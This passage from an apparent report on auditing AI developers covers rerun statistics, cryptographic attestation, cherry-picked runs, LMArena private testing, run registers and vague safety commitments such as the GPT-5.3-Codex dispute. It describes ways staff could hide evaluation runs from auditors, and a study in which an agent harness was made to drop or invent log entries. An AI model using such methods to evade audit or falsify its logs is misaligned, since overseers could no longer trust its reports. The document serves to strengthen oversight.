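This doesn't mean that external auditors catch 2.4% of fraud, because the sample includes only cases that somebody discovered and a fraud examiner chose to report. The figures also leave out frauds that the prospect of an audit deterred. And a colleague of the fraudster may notice the fraud months before the annual audit begins, which leaves the external auditor no chance to detect it first.

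Most of these cases were also quite unlike a false evaluation score. About 90% involved the theft or misuse of an employer's assets, while only 6% involved false financial statements, which are the closer parallel. Internal audit and management review are probably less useful for detecting results misreported to outsiders than for detecting theft. Managers want to catch an employee who steals from the company, but they may be responsible for the misreporting themselves.

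Fraud by large companies is closer to the AI case. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that detection depended on employees, the media and industry regulators rather than on those expected to catch fraud, such as investors, auditors and the securities regulator. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to information or stood to receive a financial reward.

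The share that nobody detects is harder to estimate, but the same three economists tried to do so using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Andersen had audited Enron, so its other clients came under intense suspicion after the Enron scandal broke in late 2001. They had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to look hard for anything Andersen had missed, as did journalists and investors.

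Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared former Andersen clients with other companies to see how often misconduct that began before the scandal was later exposed. For example, if fraud were equally common in both groups but were exposed at 3% of the former Andersen clients and only 1% of the other companies, normal scrutiny would catch at most a third of it. The share could be lower because even the intense scrutiny of former Andersen clients can miss some fraud.

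Their best estimate from the real data was also one third (33%, 95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). They estimated that 10% of large public US companies commit securities fraud in an average year. If both estimates are right, a company with no exposed fraud would still have roughly a 7% chance of committing it (6.7 ÷ 96.7).

The method works only if Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Despite Andersen's reputation, earlier studies found no difference between its clients and similar companies in how often they had to correct their accounts. The economists caution that "fraud" here means alleged fraud, since companies settled these cases out of court and nobody had proved intent.

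These estimates are more likely to overstate than understate what a procedure-focused audit of an AI developer would catch. The one-third figure is an average for two kinds of misconduct: securities fraud that auditors helped to expose, and misstated accounts that companies later had to correct. For securities fraud in general, whoever exposed it, the estimate was 47%. But auditors of public companies test the figures themselves, whereas a procedural auditor of an AI developer has a narrower job and, so far, fewer other people checking the same things. On the other hand, financial fraud can be hidden among millions of transactions, while a system card may contain only a few important scores, and an auditor with enough access could examine all of them closely.

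The estimates suggest that an audit of an AI developer should include a way for insiders to reach the auditor. More than half of the tips ACFE counted came from employees, but 21% came from customers and 11% from vendors. An AI developer's nearest equivalents to vendors are the contractors, outside experts and testing firms that help run its evaluations. They might know that a published score differs from the one they submitted, and they don't depend on the developer for their whole income.

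Employees who report without using a formal channel most often tell their direct supervisor, so the auditor may never hear about the report. An auditor could ask to see internal complaints about evaluations and offer a confidential channel of its own. In ACFE's cases, frauds lasted a median of 11 months at organisations with a formal reporting mechanism and 17 months at those without. The mechanism may not explain the whole difference, because organisations that set one up probably have better controls in general.

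A hotline alone does not guarantee that falsification will be discovered. Kobe Steel had an ethics advice line from 2000 and a whistleblowing system from 2003, but the falsification continued until the company compared reports with data in 2017. Insiders may also be afraid to speak, especially after the disputed dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026. When someone falsifies a result alone, there may be nobody else who knows about it.

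### What a rerun can detect

An auditor who doesn't want to depend on a tip can repeat the work. The easiest way is to rescore the model's stored answers. If the scoring rules are fixed, there is no random variation, so a difference of even one question needs an explanation. Rescoring would expose a mistyped score or a faulty script, but not that someone had altered the stored answers or taken them from another model. To detect that, the auditor may also need to run the test again.

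A second run rarely gives exactly the same score as the first. Suppose a developer reports 62% on an evaluation and the auditor gets 55%, each on 200 independent questions. To decide whether the gap of seven percentage points means anything, the auditor needs the standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance:

√[0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 200] = 4.9 percentage points

The gap is therefore about 1.4 standard errors, less than the two or so that statisticians commonly require before they treat a difference as real. The 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from about −3 to 17 points, so the result is compatible with either an honest report or a serious misreport.

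More questions would help. If the true scores really were 62% and 55%, the auditor would need about 770 questions per run to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The number depends heavily on the size of the gap:

| True scores | Gap | Chance of detecting it with 200 questions per run | Questions per run for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% and 59% | 3 points | 9% | about 4,200 |
| 62% and 55% | 7 points | 30% | about 770 |
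| 62% and 47% | 15 points | 86% | about 170 |
| 54% and 31% | 23 points | over 99% | about 70 |

An auditor who could run the same test on the same model would almost certainly catch the manager who turned 54% into 31%, but would probably miss one who turned 51% into 48% to get under a 50% threshold. Rerunning an evaluation is thus good at detecting large falsifications but bad at detecting small ones, which can matter just as much when a score is close to a threshold.

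An auditor can compare two runs much more precisely by using the same questions in both. Some questions are harder than others, so when each run uses its own questions, one may get a harder set, which adds to the variation in scores. With the same 200 questions, the auditor can look only at those where the runs disagree.

Suppose the model answered 100 questions correctly in both runs, 24 only in the developer's run and 10 only in the auditor's, and failed the other 66 both times. The scores are again 62% and 55%, but the standard error falls to 2.9 points, so the gap is now 2.4 standard errors, which is reasonably strong evidence of a real difference. At that rate of disagreement, an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point gap would require about 270 questions instead of 770. The benefit shrinks if the model's answers vary more between runs. If the runs had disagreed on 80 questions, with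 47 correct only in the developer's run and 33 only in the auditor's, the gap would be 1.6 standard errors.

An auditor who repeats many evaluations should also expect false alarms. If a developer reports 20 scores honestly and the auditor tests each at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will appear to differ significantly from the auditor's result. The auditor should therefore repeat any suspicious evaluation before accusing the developer.

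These calculations assume that both runs test the same model under the same conditions, which is often untrue because developers update their models. A developer may retrain a model, change the instructions it receives before each conversation, or retire the tested version. If each o3 score covered its whole problem set, the gap between 25% and 10% was about four standard errors, far too large for chance. But an auditor can't determine from the size of the gap whether the cause was a changed model, a smaller computing budget or a false report. The auditor would need the developer to keep a frozen copy of each tested model, along with the prompts, tools and computing budget used in the test.

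Private test material is another obstacle. Developers and evaluators have good reason to keep biological-weapons questions secret, because the questions might help an attacker and a model trained on them will get inflated scores. An auditor who can't use the original questions has to write or borrow others. If those are harder, the score will fall even when the developer reported its result honestly, and adding more of them won't remove the bias. The auditor could estimate the difference in difficulty by testing an older, unchanged model on both sets, but someone with access to the original questions would have to run half of that comparison. It may be easier to let the auditor run the original test on the developer's premises.

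### Proving which model produced a score

A developer can use cryptography to prove an evaluation result without handing over the model. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), which would change if even one weight changed. The developer fixes the questions and scoring rules in the same way, runs the evaluation, and produces a mathematical proof that a model with that fingerprint gave those answers and earned that score. Anyone can check the proof, and a "zero-knowledge" version reveals nothing else about the weights.

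The proof takes far more computing than the evaluation itself. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that their system could prove in under 15 minutes that a language model with 13 billion weights had computed an output correctly. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 200 questions would take 50 hours, and frontier models are much larger and often write very long answers. These proofs suit spot checks of small models better than a full set of dangerous-capability tests.

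Secure hardware is much faster. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that is meant to keep out even the machine's owner. The processor calculates fingerprints of the model and the test software, and signs a statement that this combination produced this score. It signs with a secret key from the manufacturer, so an auditor can check that the statement came from a genuine chip. This setup can also hide the test questions from the developer and the model's weights from the auditor. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that used this method to run standard benchmarks on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

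Here the auditor has to trust the chip instead of the developer's records. In October 2025, security researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that could extract secret keys from Intel and AMD's secure hardware, given physical access to the server and equipment that cost under $1,000. An attacker could use those keys to forge the signed statements. A developer that runs its own data centre has physical access, so the auditor would want the test to run on machines that somebody else controls.

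Either method would help against misdescription. If Meta had published a fingerprint of the downloadable Maverick, and LMArena had received one with the submitted version, the mismatch would have been obvious on the first day. OpenAI could have shown that the o3 it released in April was not the model behind its December score. The developer would also have to show that customers are getting the model with the published fingerprint, for example by occasionally proving that that model produced the answers they received.

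A valid proof can establish that a certain model scored 31% with certain prompts and a certain budget, but it still takes judgement to decide whether the prompts drew out the model's full ability and whether the questions were any good.

A proof about one result also cannot establish that the developer ran the evaluation only once. In the earlier example of five runs with different prompts, the developer could publish a genuine proof for the 31% run and hide the two runs above 50%. To find the missing runs, the auditor would need a full record of runs, which the proof does not provide. Leaderboards have the same problem when a developer privately tests many variants and reveals only the best.

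## Selective disclosure of test results

Selective disclosure means publishing true results while withholding others that would change a reader's conclusion. In the earlier example of five runs, the developer published a genuine score of 31% but hid two runs that scored above the 50% threshold.

Developers can leave out other things besides runs:

| What the developer leaves out | Invented example |
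|---|---|
| Runs | The team publishes the lowest of five scores |
| Model variants | The system card gives 31% for the released model but omits the 58% of a stronger version that staff use internally |
| Whole evaluations | A second test, on fixing failed laboratory work, put the model level with experts, and the card never mentions it |
| Test conditions | The model scored 31% without web search and 56% with it, and the card gives only the first figure |
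| Caveats | The model refused 40 of the 200 questions, and the scoring script marked every refusal as wrong |
| Outside findings | A specialist institute warned that the model gave useful help, and the card says only that the institute tested it |

Readers can easily miss an omitted test condition, because the report still gives a score for the evaluation. OpenAI's report on its o3 model included the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. On the version OpenAI used, where the model picks a single correct answer, o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version where they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the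 single-answer version may have been too easy to show the difference.

OpenAI stated which version it had used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, so this does not look like concealment. But a reader of the report would have concluded that the new model was no better at a potentially dangerous skill, when it probably was better.

### Withholding for security

Developers can legitimately withhold material that would help an attacker, such as biological-weapons questions or a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards. To distinguish this from selective disclosure, an auditor can ask whether the missing item would change the conclusion of a reader who understands the evaluation and the purpose of the threshold.

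The developer can leave out the text of the questions and a run that crashed after ten questions, since these would rarely change what such a reader concludes from a score of 31%. But the two runs above 50% would change the conclusion. The auditor should also consider omissions together, since nine hidden runs that each scored three points higher might change a reader's conclusion even if one would not.

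Some items are both sensitive and important. For example, if a secret technique for bypassing the safeguards raised the score from 31% to 56%, the developer could publish the 56% without revealing the technique. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, recommends that developers give sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that party in the report.

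Only someone who has seen the missing item can apply this test. The developer has seen it but has a stake in the answer, and outsiders usually don't know that anything is missing. As Brundage and colleagues point out, public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. The auditor therefore needs a list of everything the developer withheld, with the developer's reasons.

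### Reporting the best or worst of several runs

If a developer runs the same evaluation several times on the same model and publishes the highest score, that score will tend to be too high, even when the runs differ only by chance.

If the scores are independent and follow the same normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected highest score of N runs is:

μ + c × σ

The value of c depends only on N, and for 10 runs it is 1.54. On a 500-question test where the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, σ is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 2.24 percentage points. The best of 10 runs will therefore average about 3.4 points above the model's true score (1.54 × 2.24). Shorter tests leave more room for luck:

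| Number of runs | c | Expected gain, 500 questions | Expected gain, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 points | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.6 points | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 points | 7.7 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.2 points | 9.3 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 5.0 points | 11.2 points |

A developer that wants a dangerous capability to look weak gains just as much by publishing the lowest score. This matters most when the true score is near a threshold. If a model's true score is 52% and the threshold is 50%, a single run of 500 questions has about a 17% chance of scoring below the threshold. With ten runs, the chance that at least one does is about 85%.

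These figures assume that chance affects the model's answers independently in each run. If the model tends to get the same questions right every time, the scores vary less and the developer gains less by choosing among them. But varying the prompts can change the scores much more than chance does. If ten prompts had true scores with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the developer published only the lowest, that score would average about 8 points below the mean.

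In that case the lowest score is also misleading because it probably comes from a prompt that failed to bring out what the model can do, whereas an attacker would look for the best prompt. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative statistics in most cases, and say the maximum may deserve extra weight because a single dangerous answer could have serious consequences. In their invented example of good reporting, a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with better supporting software, more resources and the best of five attempts. A reader concerned with a 50% threshold would need both figures, since only the second exceeds it.

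Luck inflates the highest score. A developer could correct for this by running its best prompt once more on new questions and publishing that result with the others.

### Private testing on LMArena

Choosing among several scores inflates the reported result, and this problem led to a public dispute in 2025 about LMArena, the leaderboard where Meta had promoted a customised version of Llama 4. LMArena let developers test unreleased models under code names and published scores only for the models they released.

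In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of the site's comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To identify hidden variants, they collected comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, all from the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Another 16 apparent Meta variants on the image-task leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43.

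Models can be wrong about who trained them, and three of the Meta attributions rest on a single reply. The researchers disclosed that several of them worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they also had a stake in the subject. But private testing was clearly common, since LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models.

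How much developers gained is harder to determine. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200. They report in one part of the paper that the best of 10 variants would score about 100 points above the average, and in another that the best of 20 would score about 50 points above it. The two figures can't come from the same assumptions, because testing more variants raises the expected maximum.

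LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily, and that this spread determined the result. The formula above supports the objection. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants implies a standard deviation of 65 points, while a gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies only 27.

LMArena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new visitors voted. This is a plausible estimate of the luck involved. If each model had an even chance of winning every vote, its score would have a standard deviation of about 6 points after 3,000 votes, and the best of 50 equally good models would score about 14 points above their average.

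Singh and colleagues also ran two tests on the real leaderboard. In one, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was within ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer can still use this noise to raise its score by publishing only the better of two results.

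In the second test, two variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between them. If the published margins are 95% confidence intervals, the gap is a little over two standard errors, so at least some of it was probably real. LMArena argued that any sizeable gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. This defence is reasonable if the developer releases the variant that got the score. It applies poorly to dangerous-capability tests, where a developer could use the same freedom to find the variant or prompt with the lowest score.

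In its first public response, LMArena stressed that developers could not simply report their highest score, because it published only the score of the model they released. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, was disappointed that this response skipped the paper's point that a developer can still publish its highest score by choosing which variant to release based on the private scores.

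The site, now called Arena, has since changed some of its rules. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the site began keeping a public list of retired models in June 2025. Under Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a score from private testing is preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. This should remove most of the effect of luck on a selected score.

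Singh and colleagues had also asked the site to publish every private score permanently and to limit how many variants a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. The April 2026 policy contains neither rule. Developers may still test several variants, receive the results privately, and withdraw an unreleased model before its rating settles. Readers see a fairer score for the winning variant but do not learn how many others the developer tried.

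If a developer publishes the lowest of ten scores in a system card, no new votes will come in to correct that score. It stays in the card unless someone repeats the evaluation or finds the other nine scores.

### Finding what the developer left out

An auditor who starts from the published results can check every one thoroughly without finding any that were left out. Suppose a developer ran an evaluation 60 times and disclosed 57 of the runs. The auditor has no chance of finding the three hidden runs, whether they sample 20 of the disclosed runs or check all 57.

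A completeness test starts from an independent record of everything the developer ran. If the auditor samples 20 entries from a complete log of all 60 runs and looks for each one in the developer's disclosures, the chance of finding at least one hidden run is:

1 − (40 × 39 × 38) / (60 × 59 × 58) = 71%

The fraction is the probability that all three hidden runs are among the 40 the auditor did not pick. The auditor would need to sample 38 runs to have a 95% chance of picking at least one hidden run. But if each run has a unique identifier, a short program can match all 60, and the auditor does not need to sample.

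Several parties may each hold part of such a log. A developer's computing cluster can record who started each job and when. If the developer rents its computers, the cloud company keeps usage records that the developer can't edit. An outside firm that runs the evaluation on its own servers can count every attempt, as LMArena could. An AAL-2 auditor, who should be able to catch cherry-picked results, would see records of computing use.

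Those records need to list individual jobs. Running a test of a few hundred questions takes a tiny share of the computing that a frontier developer uses in a day, so an extra run wouldn't show up in a monthly total. Totals are much better suited to finding a hidden training run.

Staff who want to hide an evaluation could run it inside a job labelled as training, question the model through the ordinary customer interface, or have a contractor run the test. They could also log the run but label it as debugging, which would be hard to dispute because real debugging produces many abandoned runs. The auditor could read a sample of the "debugging" runs to see whether any finished with a usable score.

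Runs can also disappear by accident. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system for recording what AI agents do. In one experiment, its server reported success for 41,774 uploads but saved none of the descriptive data that should have accompanied them, because an earlier database update had failed. The uploaded files survived, but anyone relying on the server's own reports would have thought the record was complete. The researchers found this and other gaps by comparing the records with a list of what should have been there.

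A tamper-evident log can still be incomplete or false when it is written. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so that a later change breaks the chain. *Hearsay* (2026) reports a test of this on aider, a program that lets a language model work on software. The researchers made aider omit the model's reply from its log in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. All 28 logs passed the hash-chain check because nobody had changed the entries after aider wrote them.

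The same researchers found gaps they had not planted. SWE-agent, a similar and widely used program, left out some of the model's actions in 19 of 28 runs with one company's model. Of 365 unaltered records from several programs, 33 would have misled a reader. The records looked complete, and the researchers discovered the gaps only because their test environment kept a separate log outside the program. An auditor of an AI developer should likewise compare at least two logs from systems that different people control.

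Computing logs don't show whether a developer omitted a caveat or suppressed a warning from an outside expert. To find out, the auditor has to obtain the original report or ask the people who wrote it.

### Selective reporting in medicine

Researchers have measured selective disclosure most carefully in medicine, because regulators and public registries hold records of trials that never reach a journal.

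Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Companies seeking approval for a drug have to register their trials with the FDA and submit the results, which gave the researchers a list that did not depend on publication. It covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. They then searched the medical literature for each trial:

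| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the published articles, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged only 51% of all the trials, published or not, to be positive. The drugs' effects also looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. Each drug still beat a placebo when the researchers combined its trials, but by less than the journals suggested.

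Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the missing trials were never submitted to journals or were submitted and rejected. Either way, journal readers did not see the results. An auditor who checked all 51 published trials against their patient records might have caught some of the 11 whose results were misrepresented, but would have learned nothing about the 23 unpublished trials.

Researchers can also publish a trial but switch its outcomes, the measures they use to judge whether a treatment works. If they measure ten outcomes and emphasise the most favourable, they benefit in the same way as a developer that reports the best of ten runs.

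*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) looked for selective reporting of outcomes in 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a checklist under which researchers should report every planned outcome and declare any changes. The project compared the outcomes in each article with those in the protocol written before the trial or, if no such protocol was public, in the trial's registry entry.

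On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes, the ones a trial mainly sets out to test, and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without identifying them as new. The team found that 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had discrepancies that warranted a correction letter. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, with a median delay of 99 days, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none.

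Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that the team treated protocols and registry entries as the gold standard, although these can be incomplete or out of date, and cautioned readers against relying on the team's assessments. Editors also pointed out that one article may not have room for every outcome.

These objections have some merit, since researchers can have good reasons to change an outcome before anyone sees the data. But the team accepted any change that the article declared, so a sentence of explanation would have been enough. Still, the 87% figure includes every trial with any undeclared discrepancy, and many of these discrepancies may not have changed what a doctor would conclude.

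COMPare suggests that endorsing a reporting standard is not enough unless someone compares the published article with the plan. The registry entries were public, so the journals could have made this comparison themselves before publication.

Nobody holds an equivalent of the FDA's files for AI evaluations, so the share of unfavourable results that developers leave out of system cards is unknown. It could be much lower than in these studies, because a developer usually publishes its evaluations together in one document and no journal editor can reject the dull or unwelcome ones. But the developer alone decides what to include, and it wants to release the model.

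### Registering plans and runs

Medicine's main remedy is advance registration, in which researchers deposit a dated plan before they collect data. An AI developer could deposit a similar plan with an outside body. The plan would state which model the developer will test, which questions and tools it will use, how many runs it will make, how it will score them and what result would change its conclusion. If the details are sensitive, the developer could deposit a sealed copy.

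Three of the most detailed model reports from spring 2025 did not state concretely what evidence would show the developer's conclusion to be wrong. Reed and colleagues compared the reports, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the STREAM standard, which includes a criterion on whether developers specify such evidence and whether they registered it in advance.

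Auditors can't tell from a plan alone whether the developer kept to it. If the plan specifies one run and the developer secretly makes five, the published report can still match the plan. A run register addresses this by listing every run the developer starts, including failed and abandoned ones. Auditors still need the plan to detect a promised evaluation that never took place, because it would not appear in the register.

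*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), a study of language models as judges, shows what a run register might look like. The software added a log entry before and after every request to a model, so even an abandoned request left a trace. The researchers could resume an interrupted run only if its log matched the start of the fixed plan, and they locked the files once a run was complete. In both registered experiments, the software worked properly but the measurements failed a reliability threshold that the researchers had set in advance, and they published the failure.

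A developer could still test its model first and register its plan afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes one way to prevent this. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. The researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, fixed their protocol on 25 March 2026, and then applied it to six models that came out later. None of those six models was available when they registered the protocol, so they could not have seen the results beforehand.

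This safeguard is weaker for a developer, which has access to its own model long before release. The developer could register the plan before training ends, but by then it may already have tested earlier checkpoints and have a good idea of the result.

The main objection to registered plans is that much of the testing for dangerous capabilities is exploratory. A tester who notices that a model does better after a certain hint should follow this up at once, even if nobody planned to. If a fixed plan prevented this, the developer might underestimate what the model can do, which could be worse for a safety evaluation than some cherry-picking.

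One answer is to allow exploratory tests but label them as exploratory. The p-hacking project's researchers treated the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, as the confirmatory test of their protocol and the five later models as exploratory follow-ups. A developer could explore as much as it liked, then run a final, registered test with the best techniques it had found.

Plans can also change openly. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) reports a registered audit of prediction software in which the researchers logged 147 amendments and kept every negative result. This process is far more flexible than the objection supposes, though few readers will check every amendment to see whether any changed the outcome in the researchers' favor.

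A run register avoids most of the problem because testers do not have to predict anything. They can try whatever they like as long as the software logs each attempt. The developer could also commit in advance to a reporting rule, such as stating how many configurations it tried and publishing the highest score. A hidden low-scoring run would then matter little, and an auditor could focus on finding hidden high scores.

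*Reproducibility* (2025), which argues for mandatory registration in AI research, cites evidence that registration can cause stress and lengthen projects, although researchers who have tried it generally recommend it. AI conferences and journals do not require registration, and such a requirement would not cover system cards, because developers publish those themselves. A regulator or a developer's own framework would have to require registration for system cards.

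Two other proposals would address part of the problem. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that evaluation designers publicly register their plan before building the evaluation, including their criteria for selecting and excluding tasks. This would make it harder to drop inconvenient questions later, but it would not limit how often a developer ran the finished test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) proposes that developers release the logs of their internal evaluations by default, with controls on who can see them. Outsiders could then examine how a model got its published score. They would find omitted runs only if the developer released the logs of those runs or if they could compare the logs with an independent list of runs.

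The three registered projects described here studied prediction software or models that the researchers could already access. None involved a frontier developer registering dangerous-capability tests on its own unreleased model. In a reasonable first trial, one developer would register a single evaluation, an outside body would keep the run register for a few months, and an auditor would compare the register with the cluster's job records.

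## Vague commitments and unannounced changes to them

A developer can pass a procedure-focused audit without falsifying any records if its commitment is too vague to break, or if it weakens the commitment before the audit. In both cases, the auditor compares accurate records with the published text and correctly finds no breach.

### Commitments that nobody can break

Homewood and colleagues list measurability among the practical obstacles to compliance reviews. A reviewer can't measure compliance with a commitment that doesn't specify who must act, when, or what would count as a failure.

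Clauses with the word "may" are the clearest example. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, states that the company's risk assessment process "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". A developer that reassesses a released model every week satisfies this clause, but so does one that never looks at it again. A testable version might read:

> If six months have passed since the last full round of evaluations on a deployed model, or if an update raises its score on any listed benchmark by more than 10 percentage points, the evaluation team will run the full round on the current version within 30 days. The team will record the model identifier, the date and the results.

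An auditor could check this commitment against the release dates, benchmark scores and run logs, and two auditors would probably reach the same answer. The numbers in this example are invented, and an adequacy reviewer would have to judge whether they were sensible. A company could instead put such details in an internal control framework, but outsiders would then see only the vague version.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that the new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies. Google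 told the group that its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, and later said that it had also run additional ones. A numeric threshold, such as a ten-point increase in a test score, would have settled whether the increase was material.

Even when a commitment sets a precise threshold, a developer can dispute whether it applies. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model with a lying rate above 50% on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model with a rate of 71.9%, and argued that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. But the number made the conflict easy for outsiders to see.

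Precise commitments can also make misreporting more tempting. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Under that version, a model that crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Still, if a developer replaces a vague commitment with a strict one, auditors can check compliance more easily but have more reason to doubt the developer's evaluation scores.

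### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had not implemented the misalignment safeguards that the framework requires for such a model. If so, OpenAI also broke California's new law, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI disputes that it violated the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

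The disputed wording is in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For models with High cybersecurity capability, one column lists, among others, safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition.

The column beside it describes the risk that a model able to bypass OpenAI's technical safeguards could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise the company's ability to manage all other risks. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

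In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI called the wording of its safeguard requirement "ambiguous" and said it had meant the requirement to apply only to models with both capabilities. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law.

On balance, the text favours the Midas Project's reading, though OpenAI's is possible. The heading of the safeguards column calls them "risk-specific", and the misalignment risk in that row does depend on long-range autonomy. But another table in the framework already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has long-range autonomy and a High capability in any tracked category, so on OpenAI's reading the cybersecurity entry would add little to that requirement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness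 Framework*, a forum post from before the dispute, also said that High cybersecurity capability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards.

OpenAI also had limited evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy, which it said it had no robust way to measure. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but did not take the same precaution with autonomy. US government testers found that the model continued to make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. This suggests some capacity for long independent work, but does not show that the model could carry out an entire attack without direction.

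OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use would have been inadequate for a report on safeguards against internal deployment risks. If the Midas Project has read the table correctly, OpenAI's system card is strong evidence of a breach.

When Nolan reported the claim on 10 February, there had been no official ruling on it, and the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Gallagher's later account mentions no ruling and notes that no independent body can settle such disputes before a release. In July, experts again questioned OpenAI's compliance with the same safeguard, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026).

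A compliance auditor could not have used test logs and approvals to settle this dispute, which is mainly about what the text means. But the auditor could have asked for internal documents from before the release. If staff had written in 2025 that the safeguards applied only to models with both capabilities, OpenAI's explanation would be credible. If that condition first appeared in February 2026, it would look more like a change to the commitment. Without such documents, the auditor should report the result under each reading.

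OpenAI has since replaced the Preparedness Framework with its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the framework that California law requires. It still uses the Preparedness Framework, including for practices that go beyond its legal duties, so a future breach of that document alone might not break the law.

Anthropic did something similar in December 2025, when it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher thinks this document is much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, and that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against it because the company designed it to be easy to satisfy. That is a critic's judgement, but it means readers of an audit need to know which of the developer's documents the auditor used.

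### How often developers leave changes unannounced

When developers revise their frameworks, most publish some account of what they changed, such as a changelog or blog post. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much of the change these accounts disclosed.

The study collected the public versions of frameworks from 12 developers. Seven had published more than one labelled version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions from these seven. A commitment was any statement that bound the developer to a practice, however weakly, so clauses with "may" counted as well as those with "must".

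One of Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding, following written rules, and Zhu then reviewed the doubtful cases. For each commitment in the earlier version, they looked for its counterpart in the later one and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. They also recorded new commitments.

A change was material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the developer would disclose, or what followed from a result. In one framework, for example, a safety case that "will be updated through red-teaming" became one that "may be updated if deemed necessary".

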